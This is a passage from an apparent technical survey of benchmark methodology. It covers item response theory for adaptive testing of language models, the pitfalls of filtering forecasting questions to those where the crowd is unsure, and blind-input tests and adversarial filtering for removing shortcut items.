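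If there are enough items at every level and no guessing, strong and weak test-takers both pass about half of the items they see. Their raw pass rates then reveal almost nothing about who is better. They differ in how difficult their items were, so the score has to be the ability estimate. To give a more familiar number, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses the estimated ability to predict the answers to the items that weren't asked, and reports an estimated pass rate for the whole benchmark.

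Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried adaptive testing on language models during training. They estimated item parameters for six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models on a public leaderboard. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and measured how many places the prediction was off.

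With ten random items scored by accuracy, predicted ranks were off by an average of 20.0 places. Scoring random items by estimated ability reduced this error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the choice of items barely mattered for predicting ranks in a long test.

The choice of items still affected noise, meaning how much a model's score varied from one saved version to the next. With 500 items, a measure of this noise was 10.2 for accuracy, 10.9 for ability estimated from random items and 4.9 for adaptive testing. Two of the earlier methods that Hofmann and colleagues tested used item response theory to choose one fixed subset for all models, and these could be noisier than random sampling. Hofmann and colleagues also found that the number of items needed for a given precision changed a lot.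 For one model on one benchmark, it rose from around 20 early in training to more than 80 midway.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same method to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass. They set aside ten models at a time, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked whether a small subset of items ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. They chose the fixed subset in the table with a greedy method, which keeps adding whichever item most reduces the total standard error across the models not set aside. The last three columns give the rank correlation with the full benchmark.

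| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

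The result in the first row is impressive, but random selection catches up after about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive method soon runs out of them.

On SafetyBench, adaptive testing did worse than random selection, which reached a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 items. Adaptive testing hadn't reached that after 3,000. A fixed subset spread over four levels of difficulty reached 0.91, better than methods that chose items only by how informative they were. Perhaps the most informative items cover only part of what the full benchmark tests. In all six cases the correlation is with the full benchmark's ranking, so a high correlation shows only that the subset is a good substitute for the benchmark, and whether the benchmark measures safety is a separate question.

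When the purpose is to rank models, a test can stop even earlier. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) stop testing two neighbouring models once confident which is better, and use the remaining items on closer pairs. Using 2% of the items, they reached a Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the full ranking, 0.13 more than random sampling. However, estimating the item parameters beforehand takes a lot of work, and the savings outweigh it only after about 70 model evaluations.

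Adaptive tests are also awkward to publish because each model takes a different test, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce (*Are We Testing Too Much?*, 2026). She and Lin had the best results with adaptive testing but deployed a fixed subset because it was simpler to run. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one question from each. They deliberately included very easy and very hard questions to reproduce the pass rate on the full benchmark.

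### More than one ability

On the two-parameter curve, the more able of two models has the better chance on every item. This can't be right if one model is better at logic and the other at grammar.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Besides estimating each model's ability and each item's difficulty, they placed the models and items on a map so that a model does better on items close to it. Items with the same correct answer often ended up near each other. For example, the 250 navigation questions formed two separate groups, the 145 whose answer is "no" and the 105 whose answer is "yes".

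This looks like a habit of some models leaning towards "yes" and others towards "no", although Luo and colleagues note that items with different answers may also differ in content. They estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers were correct, and removed that part. After this adjustment, two models whose totals had differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

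If a test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model that tends to answer "yes" gains about as much on one half of the items as it loses on the other. A subset chosen for its most informative items may not keep that balance, so filtering could make this tendency look like a difference in ability.

She and Lin's results show that assuming a single ability can make adaptive testing less accurate. They tested a data-analysis agent on a 519-question benchmark, using 287 earlier runs to estimate the item parameters and 287 later ones to check the results. With 100 questions, adaptive testing with one ability missed the full pass rate by 2.92 percentage points on average, practically the same as random sampling at 2.94. Allowing several abilities cut the error to 1.97 points. Hofmann and colleagues also tried several abilities and got worse results, so the extra complexity doesn't always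 help.

### Items and models that aren't independent

The standard errors above are correct only if, among test-takers of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. Ten questions about the same passage break this rule, because someone who misreads the passage may fail all ten. If the ten answers always agreed, they would contain only as much information as one, and the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.

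Test-takers can be too similar as well. Many language models are variants of one another, and Takayama and Shimizu (2026) warn in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that related models may not count as independent respondents. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add another respondent. To limit similarity between models, Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

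### Parameters from too few models, or from old ones

Takayama and Shimizu explain that a large exam board can estimate item parameters from a great many students, while AI researchers often have only tens or hundreds of models, which makes their estimates much less precise. Difficulty estimates are especially unreliable for items with low discrimination. The fitting procedure estimates the curve's slope and intercept, then divides the intercept by the slope to get the difficulty. When the slope is close to zero, a tiny change in it can change the difficulty a lot.

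*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) measured the effect with only 18 models available. It used fitted curves to estimate how similar the items were to each other, and repeated this with different groups of models. The similarities from different groups had a correlation of only 0.30 on one benchmark and 0.65 on another.

Mandujano Reyes studied how such uncertainty affects the choice of items. The usual method calculates an item's information as though its difficulty were known exactly, but he averaged the information over a range of plausible difficulties. For the strongest model, the share of items giving almost no information fell from 88% to 6.5%, so most of them had looked uninformative only because the usual method treated imprecise difficulty estimates as exact.

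The two methods also ranked the items differently. The correlation between their rankings was +0.28 a quarter of the way up the ability range and −0.40 three quarters of the way up, where items that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other. Filtering with the usual method may therefore mean selecting items based on estimation error.

The averaged version recovered the full ranking of the models better than the usual method in eight of ten comparisons, but neither reliably beat random selection. With 1,000 items and simple accuracy as the score, Kendall's τ was 0.69 for the usual method, 0.87 for the averaged version and about 0.89 for random selection. Mandujano Reyes points out that the full ranking came from the same fitted curves, so any reasonable sample can recover it easily. That explains why random selection did well, but not why the usual method did so much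 worse.

He also finds that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models can be confidently put in order, but the wide uncertainty behind this result probably comes mostly from his approximation. With 29,309 items, the sampling error of a model's accuracy is at most about 0.3 percentage points, while the scores in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of strong and weak models had a standard deviation of about 21 points.

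If none of the older models passed an item, their results show only that it is very hard. Hofmann and colleagues explain that such items all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test will quickly give these items to a much stronger new model, but it can't distinguish the merely hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. They recommend re-estimating the parameters regularly.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that, for models outside the range of the older ones, it is difficult to improve on the average score from a random sample. The paper reports that its own method of selecting items does improve on it. But the method switches to random selection when many items have identical records of passes and failures among the older models, because the new model's results may still differ between those items.

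### Items that better test-takers fail

Some items have negative discrimination, meaning that the chance of passing them falls as ability rises. A simple way to find such items is to correlate passing each item with the score on the rest of the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) does this for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. One item had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them.

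When strong models disagree with an item's answer key, the usual suspicion is that the item is faulty, for example because the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong. Land and Bikel used this pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks and found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. However, their check also relied on the judgments of strong models, so it was not fully independent of the search.

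A filter based on information alone won't catch items with negative discrimination (a). The formula contains a², so an item with a = −2 appears as valuable as one with a = 2. In a sense it is, since failing an item with a reversed answer key is evidence of ability, but a scorer who counts it as a failure penalises the better model. Hofmann and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues allow only positive values of a, so a reversed item tends to get a very low discrimination and adaptive testing rarely selects it. Balkır and colleagues remove items with a negative correlation before they start.

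But negative discrimination doesn't prove that an item is faulty. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) suggests that lopsided data may also cause it, and gives the example of a dataset in which more than 70% of the cases belong to one class. Finley's tornado forecasts show how this could happen. Whenever he raised a false alarm, he failed an item that the rule of never forecasting a tornado passed, although his forecasts were more informative overall.

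Forecasting questions can have negative discrimination purely by bad luck. Suppose well-informed forecasters give an event a 70% chance, badly informed ones give it 40%, and the scorer only marks forecasts as right or wrong. If the event doesn't happen, the informed group fails and the other group passes. If the 70% forecasts are well calibrated, this will happen on about 30% of such questions, and removing those questions as faulty would make the informed group look infallible.

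## Selecting forecasting questions on which the crowd is unsure

Forecasting sites publish a running probability for each question, either a market price or a combination of their users' forecasts. A researcher who wants near-even items can use this crowd forecast as the reference and keep only the questions where it lies in a middle band, such as 30% to 70%. The crowd forecast exists before the event, so the researcher can apply the filter without looking at the outcomes. (A later section covers filters that do look.)

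One reason to test only on questions where the crowd is unsure is that anyone can copy a confident crowd forecast, such as 97%. AI systems tend to look much better against the crowd on these near-even questions than on others, but some of that improvement comes from selecting the questions this way.

### A lead that mostly disappeared

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a forecasting system from two versions of GPT-4. It searched for news articles, summarised them, made six forecasts and averaged them after trimming the extremes. The system is weak by today's standards. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems level with superforecasters, who are elite human forecasters. The 2024 experiment is still useful because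 it applied the same band to two sets of questions.

The questions came from five forecasting sites. Halawi and colleagues tuned the system on a validation set of 840 questions and kept another 914 as a test set. The system forecast each question on up to five dates, each time using only news from before that date, and they compared each forecast with the crowd's at the same time.

The crowd beat the system on the full test set. But Halawi and colleagues had looked for the system's strengths in the validation results and found that it easily beat the crowd on questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. They then checked the same range on the test set.

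| Questions | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Skill score against the crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test set, all | 0.179 | 0.149 | −0.20 |
| Validation set, crowd at 30–70% | 0.199 | 0.246 | +0.19 |
| Test set, crowd at 30–70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | +0.01 |

The lead inside the band fell from 0.047 to 0.002, less than the standard error of either score (0.004 for the system and 0.003 for the crowd). Halawi and colleagues add that these standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation treats forecasts of the same question on different dates as independent.

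A calibrated forecaster who always says either 50% + d or 50% − d has an expected Brier score of 0.25 − d². On the validation questions, the system's score matches that of such a forecaster who says 73% or 27%. On the test questions, its score matches that of one who says 61% or 39%, and the crowd's matches that of one who says 60% or 40%.

Some shrinkage on new questions is normal when you pick the best-looking of several subsets, because a subset's score is partly luck. The band was one of three favourable conditions that Halawi and colleagues found in the validation data. Another was an early forecast, since the system beat the crowd at the first three of the five dates. On the test set it lost at those dates, by 0.186 to 0.162. They had also used validation scores to choose the prompts, the number of articles and the averaging method, which made the system's validation results look better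 still.

Memorization may have contributed too. All the validation questions had resolved before June 2023, so the newer GPT-4 model's training data could have included some of the outcomes. The test questions all opened after that data ended.

Halawi and colleagues handled this properly by choosing the band on one set of questions and reporting the result on another. Without the test set, a reader would have concluded that the system was far better than the crowd on uncertain questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* recommends fixing the scoring method before collecting any data, because afterwards you can usually find a method that supports the result you wanted. The edges of a band are part of the method, and someone who can choose between 30–70%, 40–60% and 35–65% after seeing the scores has three chances to get a good result.

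The system's lead over the crowd on the test set was larger, 0.240 to 0.247, when all three conditions were met (an unsure crowd, an early date and at least five relevant articles). Only 22% of the forecasts met all three. Halawi and colleagues call this lead significant, but it is a little over 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

The band alone kept 51% of the forecasts. If we treat the overall scores as averages over forecasts, which is roughly right, the other 49% must have averaged about 0.118 for the system and 0.054 for the crowd. So the system's error was more than twice the crowd's on the forecasts the filter removed.

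### Results by how unsure the market was

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) shows the whole range instead of a single band. It took 150 yes/no markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and asked ten language models for a forecast at five points in each market's life, from just after it opened to just before it closed. The models could search the web for pages from before the forecast date but couldn't see the market price. The skill scores use the market price at the time of the forecast as the reference, so a score above 0 means the model beat the market.

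| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–60% ("toss-up") | 129 | +0.301 | +0.217 | −0.123 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% ("hard") | 100 | +0.074 | −0.001 | −0.238 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% ("medium") | 267 | −0.188 | −0.433 | −0.857 |
| Under 10% or over 90% ("easy") | 254 | −0.692 | −1.069 | −1.502 |
| All | 750 | −0.068 | −0.252 | −0.615 |

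Seven of the ten models beat the market on the near-even questions, but none beat it overall. On the easy questions, all ten did much worse than the market, with scores from −0.692 to −1.680. If Lee and colleagues had kept only the near-even questions, they could have reported that most leading models forecast better than a real-money market.

Claude's +0.301 would be a big lead if it held up. The market's Brier score on toss-ups must have been close to 0.25, so Claude's was about 0.175. A forecaster would be expected to get about that score by correctly giving each event a 77% or 23% chance when the market price implied 50%. But Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call their results descriptive. In their Polymarket study, Li and colleagues resampled the questions that two models had both answered to get an interval for the difference between the models' Brier scores. The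 same method would work for a model and a market.

Lee and colleagues also warn that their tiers don't measure how hard a question is in itself. They define difficulty by the market price and then compare models against that same price, so the tiers show only where a model does relatively well against the market.

### Why the band favours the challenger

Imagine two equally good forecasters, Ana and Ben. Ana knows enough to give a calibrated 95% or 5% on half of the questions, while Ben can only say 50% on those. On the other half, it's the other way round. Both have an average Brier score of (0.0475 + 0.25)/2 = 0.149.

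If we keep only the questions on which Ana says 50%, she scores 0.25 and Ben scores 0.0475, which gives him a skill score of 0.81 against her. If we keep the questions on which Ben says 50%, Ana gets the 0.81. The filtered score does show that Ben knows things Ana doesn't, but he isn't the better forecaster. (A later section describes tests that measure this added information without dropping questions.)

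In the studies above, the crowd is in Ana's position. Much of a crowd's skill lies in telling very likely events from very unlikely ones, and the filter removes the questions where it has done this. Inside a 30–70% band, a calibrated crowd can't have an expected score below 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The challenger can still forecast 5% or 95%, and could in principle score close to 0.

On Halawi's full test set, the crowd beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.101 and the system beat it by 0.071. Inside the band, the crowd's margin fell to 0.010 and the system's to 0.012. The filter brought the two nearly level because it removed most of both margins, and more of the crowd's.

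Hedging, meaning forecasts that stay too close to 50%, also costs less inside the band. Suppose the market is perfectly calibrated and a forecaster copies the price but moves it halfway to 50%. When the price is 5%, she says 27.5%, and the formula from the first section gives

expected Brier score = 0.05 × 0.95 + (0.275 − 0.05)² = 0.0475 + 0.0506 = 0.0981

The price itself scores 0.0475, so her skill score is 1 − 0.0981/0.0475 = −1.07. When the price is 45%, she forecasts 47.5% and scores almost as well as the price.

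| Market price | Her forecast | Price's expected Brier score | Her expected Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 27.5% | 0.0475 | 0.0981 | −1.07 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.0900 | 0.1300 | −0.44 |
| 20% | 35% | 0.1600 | 0.1825 | −0.14 |
| 35% | 42.5% | 0.2275 | 0.2331 | −0.02 |
| 45% | 47.5% | 0.2475 | 0.2481 | −0.003 |

She is equally timid in every row, but near 50% she has less distance to move, and the skill score divides her error by a larger number. That division makes any kind of error look smaller near 50%. Being ten percentage points away from the true probability always adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, which is 21% of the reference's score at a price of 5% but only 4% at 50%.

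The hedger's skill scores rise as the market price approaches 50%, much as the models' scores do in *TimeSeek*. On the easy markets, GPT-5.2 scored −1.069, almost exactly what the hedger would score if every market were priced at 5% or 95%. But on the medium markets it scored −0.433, about three times as bad as the hedger's −0.14 at a price of 20%, so it must have been making other errors.

Halawi and colleagues noticed that their system rarely gave low probabilities, and they suspect that its safety training taught it to hedge. But they also found that the system was well calibrated, which suggests that it may have lacked information instead. A forecaster who knows only that about 30% of such events happen will say 30%. If the market has good reason to say 5%, she gets the same Brier score as someone who believes 5% but says 30% out of caution. Selecting only questions on which the crowd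 is unsure hides both problems, because it removes the questions where the market says 5%.

### What hedging can't explain

Hedging can explain why a model looks less bad near 50%, but not why Claude scored +0.301. If the market is calibrated, a forecast based only on the price can't beat the price on average, because its expected squared error is higher by the squared distance between the two. In the table above, the hedger's skill score approaches zero but never becomes positive. Claude's positive score requires a miscalibrated market, leaked answers, luck, or information that the price lacked.

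Claude's larger disagreements with the market are some evidence that it had information the price did not reflect. On 68 of the toss-up forecasts, Claude was more than 20 points away from the price, and it won 80.9% of them, presumably meaning that its forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was. If the market had been right and Claude's disagreements had been noise, it would have won about half.

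On the easy markets, where the price was under 10% or over 90%, Claude disagreed by more than 20 points 81 times and won only 19.8% of the time, with a skill score of −0.720. A forecast that far from the price can win only if the unlikely outcome happens, which in a calibrated market would be less than 10% of the time. Claude won about twice that often, so its disagreements probably contained information here too, which a filter that keeps only near-even questions would discard. Its mistake was probably to move too far from the price, since giving the unlikely outcome about 20% in all of these cases would have beaten the market.

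When a market is miscalibrated, hedging alone can earn a positive skill score. Suppose events priced at 70% happen only 60% of the time. The market's expected Brier score on them is 0.24 + 0.1² = 0.25. The hedger, who moves halfway from the market price to 50%, forecasts 60% and has an expected score of 0.24. This gives her a skill score of +0.04 without knowing anything about the events.

A price near 50% may also mean that hardly anyone has traded yet. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with prices on Manifold, where the creator of a market sets the opening probability and the default is 50%. If nobody had bet before a model's training data ended, it used the opening probability as the crowd's forecast. This is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but a filter for near-even prices would include any of these markets that opened near 50%, even though no crowd had considered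 the question.

Something similar may have happened on Kalshi. Claude's skill score was +0.167 just after the markets opened and −0.829 just before they closed. Prices tend to move away from 50% as the outcome becomes clearer, so the toss-ups probably include many new markets with few traders. Lee and colleagues required at least $5,000 of trading in each market, but if that is the total over the market's life, there may have been little trading on the first day. To tell whether a price near 50% reflects an unsure crowd or a lack of traders, a researcher would need to set a minimum amount of trading before each forecast, or compare toss-ups with other prices from markets of the same age.

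The filter can also remove badly priced markets. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a set of related markets on how much precipitation would fall in Dallas. The prices implied a higher probability of more than three inches than of more than two, which is impossible. A model detected the contradiction, found that public weather data also disagreed with the market price, and gave that price less weight. The price had implied a probability near 0% or 100%, so a filter that keeps only mid-range probabilities would have excluded the question.

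Leaked answers improve a model's Brier score most on near-even questions. If a model knows the answers to 10% of these questions and copies a market price of 50% on the rest, its skill score is 0.10.

Tests of models on past events often leak answers, because search engines sometimes return pages newer than their stated date. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses and outside research, treats claims that AI matches superforecasters as suspect if they rest on such tests. One system it discusses, AIA Forecaster, had leaks in 1.65% of its search results. On Halawi's test set, leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions in the band would be enough to produce the system's lead of 0.002. Leaks alone could explain Claude's toss-up score only if they affected about 30% of the forecasts, which seems too many.

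### How many questions it takes

Ruling out luck can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the crowd gives 50% to every question, but half of the events really have a 60% chance and the other half a 40% chance, and one forecaster can tell which is which. As an earlier section showed, this improves her score by 0.01 per question on average. On a single question, though, she gains 0.09 if the more likely outcome happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, so the standard deviation of her gain is 0.098, almost ten times the average. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.098/√n, so it takes about 385 questions for a gain of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

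If she can tell 50% + d events from 50% − d events, the same calculation gives n = 4/d² − 16.

| What she can tell apart | Gain per question | Questions needed for two standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% from 45% | 0.0025 | 1,584 |
| 60% from 40% | 0.01 | 384 |
| 70% from 30% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 80% from 20% | 0.09 | 28 |

Even with this many questions, she has only about an even chance of getting a lead of two standard errors, because her actual gain will fall below its average about half the time. She needs about 775 questions to have an 80% chance in the 60%/40% case.

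The filter makes it harder to collect enough questions. In *TimeSeek*, 17% of the forecasts were on toss-ups, so a researcher would need more than 2,200 forecasts to get 385 in the band. The discarded questions aren't necessarily less informative. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster can tell 1% events from 9% events, she gains only 0.0016 per question, but her results are much less noisy, so she needs about 460 questions. That is not many more than a forecaster who can tell 60% events from 40% events needs.

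In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) considers a forecaster who knows nothing and answers 40% or 60% at random on 100 questions, where each event has exactly a 50% chance. She has around a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster who says 50% every time. In this special case the guessers' scores are independent, so with ten guessers the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 80%. Testing ten models on toss-up questions and reporting only the best score carries the same risk.

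Aldous also simulated a more varied tournament, with true probabilities from 5% to 95% and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best never won. This is because the best forecasters all give nearly the same numbers and get nearly the same score, while a few of the many worse ones get lucky and score higher. He concedes that his assumption of independent errors is unrealistic, since real contestants read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes.

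Correcting for the number of entrants helps. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied this correction to 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting systems, and found that none had beaten the market prices they were given.

The 385 questions also have to be independent. In *TimeSeek*, up to five of a model's toss-up forecasts can be about the same market and share its outcome, so the 129 forecasts could come from as few as 26 markets. Suppose Claude always gave a calibrated 77% or 23%. Its lead would be about 3.7 standard errors if the forecasts were all on different markets, but only 1.7 if they came from 26 markets and Claude never changed its forecast for a market. The true figure is probably in between, before allowing for Claude being the best of ten models.

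Metaculus proposes counting a repeated question as half a question the second time, a third the third time, and so on, so five forecasts on one market would count as 2.3 questions. It uses another formula for different but related questions, under which 64 questions about whether particular teams will win the same basketball tournament count as about six. When Metaculus tried these weights on its tournament for AI forecasters, one bot fell from 18th place to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

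Keeping only the questions near 50% would leave fewer questions for detecting a difference between forecasters, and even large tournaments can end without a clear winner. *AI Forecasting in 2026* mentions a live comparison on 64 markets that was too small to show a difference in accuracy between AIA Forecaster and the market price. In the latest Metaculus tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for this gap, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

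### How tournaments choose their questions

Tournament organisers also want questions of middling difficulty, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the "Goldilocks zone", but they usually choose them in advance, by judgment. In Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, he tells forecasters to avoid "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can nearly answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can predict better than chance. His advice is about where forecasters should spend effort, but test designers have the same reasons to follow it. Keeping only questions with crowd forecasts near 50% removes the clocklike ones but not the cloud-like ones, because a good crowd will say 50% about something that nobody can predict.

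IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which Tetlock's team won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the intelligence community picked the more than 200 questions in the first two years, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the organisers aimed for questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. His source is a conversation with one superforecaster, so the range may be approximate.

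This avoids the unfairness in the example of Ana and Ben, because contestants' forecasts don't affect which questions stay in. The range is also much wider than 40–60%, so contestants still have to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and hedging still lowers their scores. At a price of 10%, the forecaster who moves halfway to 50% has a skill score of −0.44.

Questions also don't stay uncertain. The winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of their daily forecasts. If good forecasters had stayed between 40% and 60%, they would have expected to be right at most 60% of the time. Some questions must have been easier than they looked to the organisers, and others became easier as news came in. A researcher who applies the filter every day, instead of once at the start, will drop a question as soon as the crowd works out the answer. The crowd then gets no credit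 for working it out, and a model that takes another month to reach the same answer loses no points for being slow.

Automated question writers have had the same difficulty hitting a target range. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts. They told the agents to aim for questions with a probability between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%. Gemini 3 Pro got a Brier score of 0.134 on the finished set. If its forecasts had been calibrated and all between 30% and 70%, it could have expected 0.21 at best. A forecaster who was 84% sure of every answer, and right 84% of the time, would score 0.134. So a large share of the questions were well outside the ideal range, at least for a strong model that had done some research.

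Bosse and colleagues also planned to remove questions to which a simple AI forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but they kept them because there were so few. They define a difficult question as one on which more intelligence and more effort lead to better forecasts, and a probability near 50% doesn't guarantee that. To check whether their questions were difficult in this sense, they tested several models on the whole set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. Extra effort, in the form of breaking questions into smaller ones, also improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 on a subset.

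## Removing items that shortcuts can answer

Most benchmarks don't have a crowd forecast to filter on. Their designers instead look for items that a model can answer when something essential is missing, such as the video that the question is about. If a model does well without the video, the wording must contain a shortcut or the model must already know the answer. Deleting those items can make the test worse, because it can leave only items on which a cue in the wording points to the wrong answer. If each item has two options, a model can then answer correctly by choosing the one the cue doesn't point to.

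### Tests with part of the question missing

These partial-input tests became well known through language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the premise is "A woman is playing the violin on a street corner" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is making music". If the dataset's writers often used words like "nobody" in contradictions, a model could answer correctly without reading the premise.

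In 2018, two research groups showed that models given only the hypothesis could do much better than always choosing the most common label. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later measured this on SNLI, a large dataset for language inference. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 72.0% right from the hypothesis alone and 92.6% when it also had the premise. Guessing would get about 33%.

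*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which is about traffic videos, turns the test into two numbers:

blind gap = accuracy without the video − accuracy from random guessing

visual gain = accuracy with the video − accuracy without it

The same formulas work for questions about images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. It answered 456 (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so the blind gap is 23.8 percentage points and the visual gain only 17.7. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images.

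The result of a blind test also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues left out the image without saying so, GPT-5.1 tended to describe an image that didn't exist and answer from that. It did worse on most types of question when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who tells the model to guess without the image may therefore underestimate how many items it can answer blind.

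A blind test can also miss shortcuts that a model hasn't learned yet. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a test into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored every part. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, this training raised a small model's blind score from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it barely changed the score (34.2 before, 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly when blind, presumably because it already knew a lot about the subjects.

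The learnable patterns can be very simple. CV-Bench, another benchmark that Brown and colleagues tested, includes questions that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. *TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a video benchmark had 186 questions meant to catch models inventing things, and the correct answer to every one was "Unable to answer".

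Such problems are common. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. On 78 of them, either Claude Opus 5, given the answer options but not the question, or a rule of always choosing the same position did significantly better than chance. On 35, methods that used no video frames came close to the accuracy of a model given the video. The share of benchmarks with this second problem was 19% among those released up to 2024 and 34% among those released since. Song and colleagues suspect that the newer ones are worse because language models helped to write the questions.

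### A filter that also removes lucky guesses

*EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a blind test as a filter. Its benchmark, ExAct, has 3,521 questions about skilled activities, from basketball to playing the piano. Each question shows a video clip and five comments, one from an expert and four wrong ones that a language model wrote. If the wrong comments are small edits of the right one, a model may be able to spot the original by comparing the five.

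To prevent this, Yi and colleagues first required the wrong comments to be about as long as the right one. They then gave several language models the five comments without the video and asked which best matched it. They deleted the question if more than 20% of the models chose the expert's comment, because random guessing would achieve 20%.

This rule also deletes some questions that have no shortcut. If five models guessed independently, each with a 20% chance of being right, at least two would be right on 26% of the questions, and the rule would delete them. On the remaining questions, the same guesses would be right only 11% of the time, which looks like proof that the text is useless. But if the five models guessed again on those questions, they would be right 20% of the time. A fair check needs new answers, preferably from models that weren't used in the filtering.

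Asadi and colleagues use a stricter rule, removing a question if even one model answers it correctly without the image. Using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, they removed 77% of MicroVQA. Three models guessing independently on five-option questions would remove 49% of them by luck, and ten models would remove 89%. They say that scores on the remaining questions are only good for comparing the models used for the filtering.

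### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deals with luck by testing each item many times. Adversarial filtering means removing the items that a chosen model, the adversary, gets right. Le Bras and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Train the adversary, such as RoBERTa, on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Then use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called a representation.
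2. Split those items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part, and let it predict the answers in the other. Do this for many random splits.
3. Calculate each item's predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. If an item was in the prediction part 40 times and the classifiers got it right 36 times, its score is 0.9.
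4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
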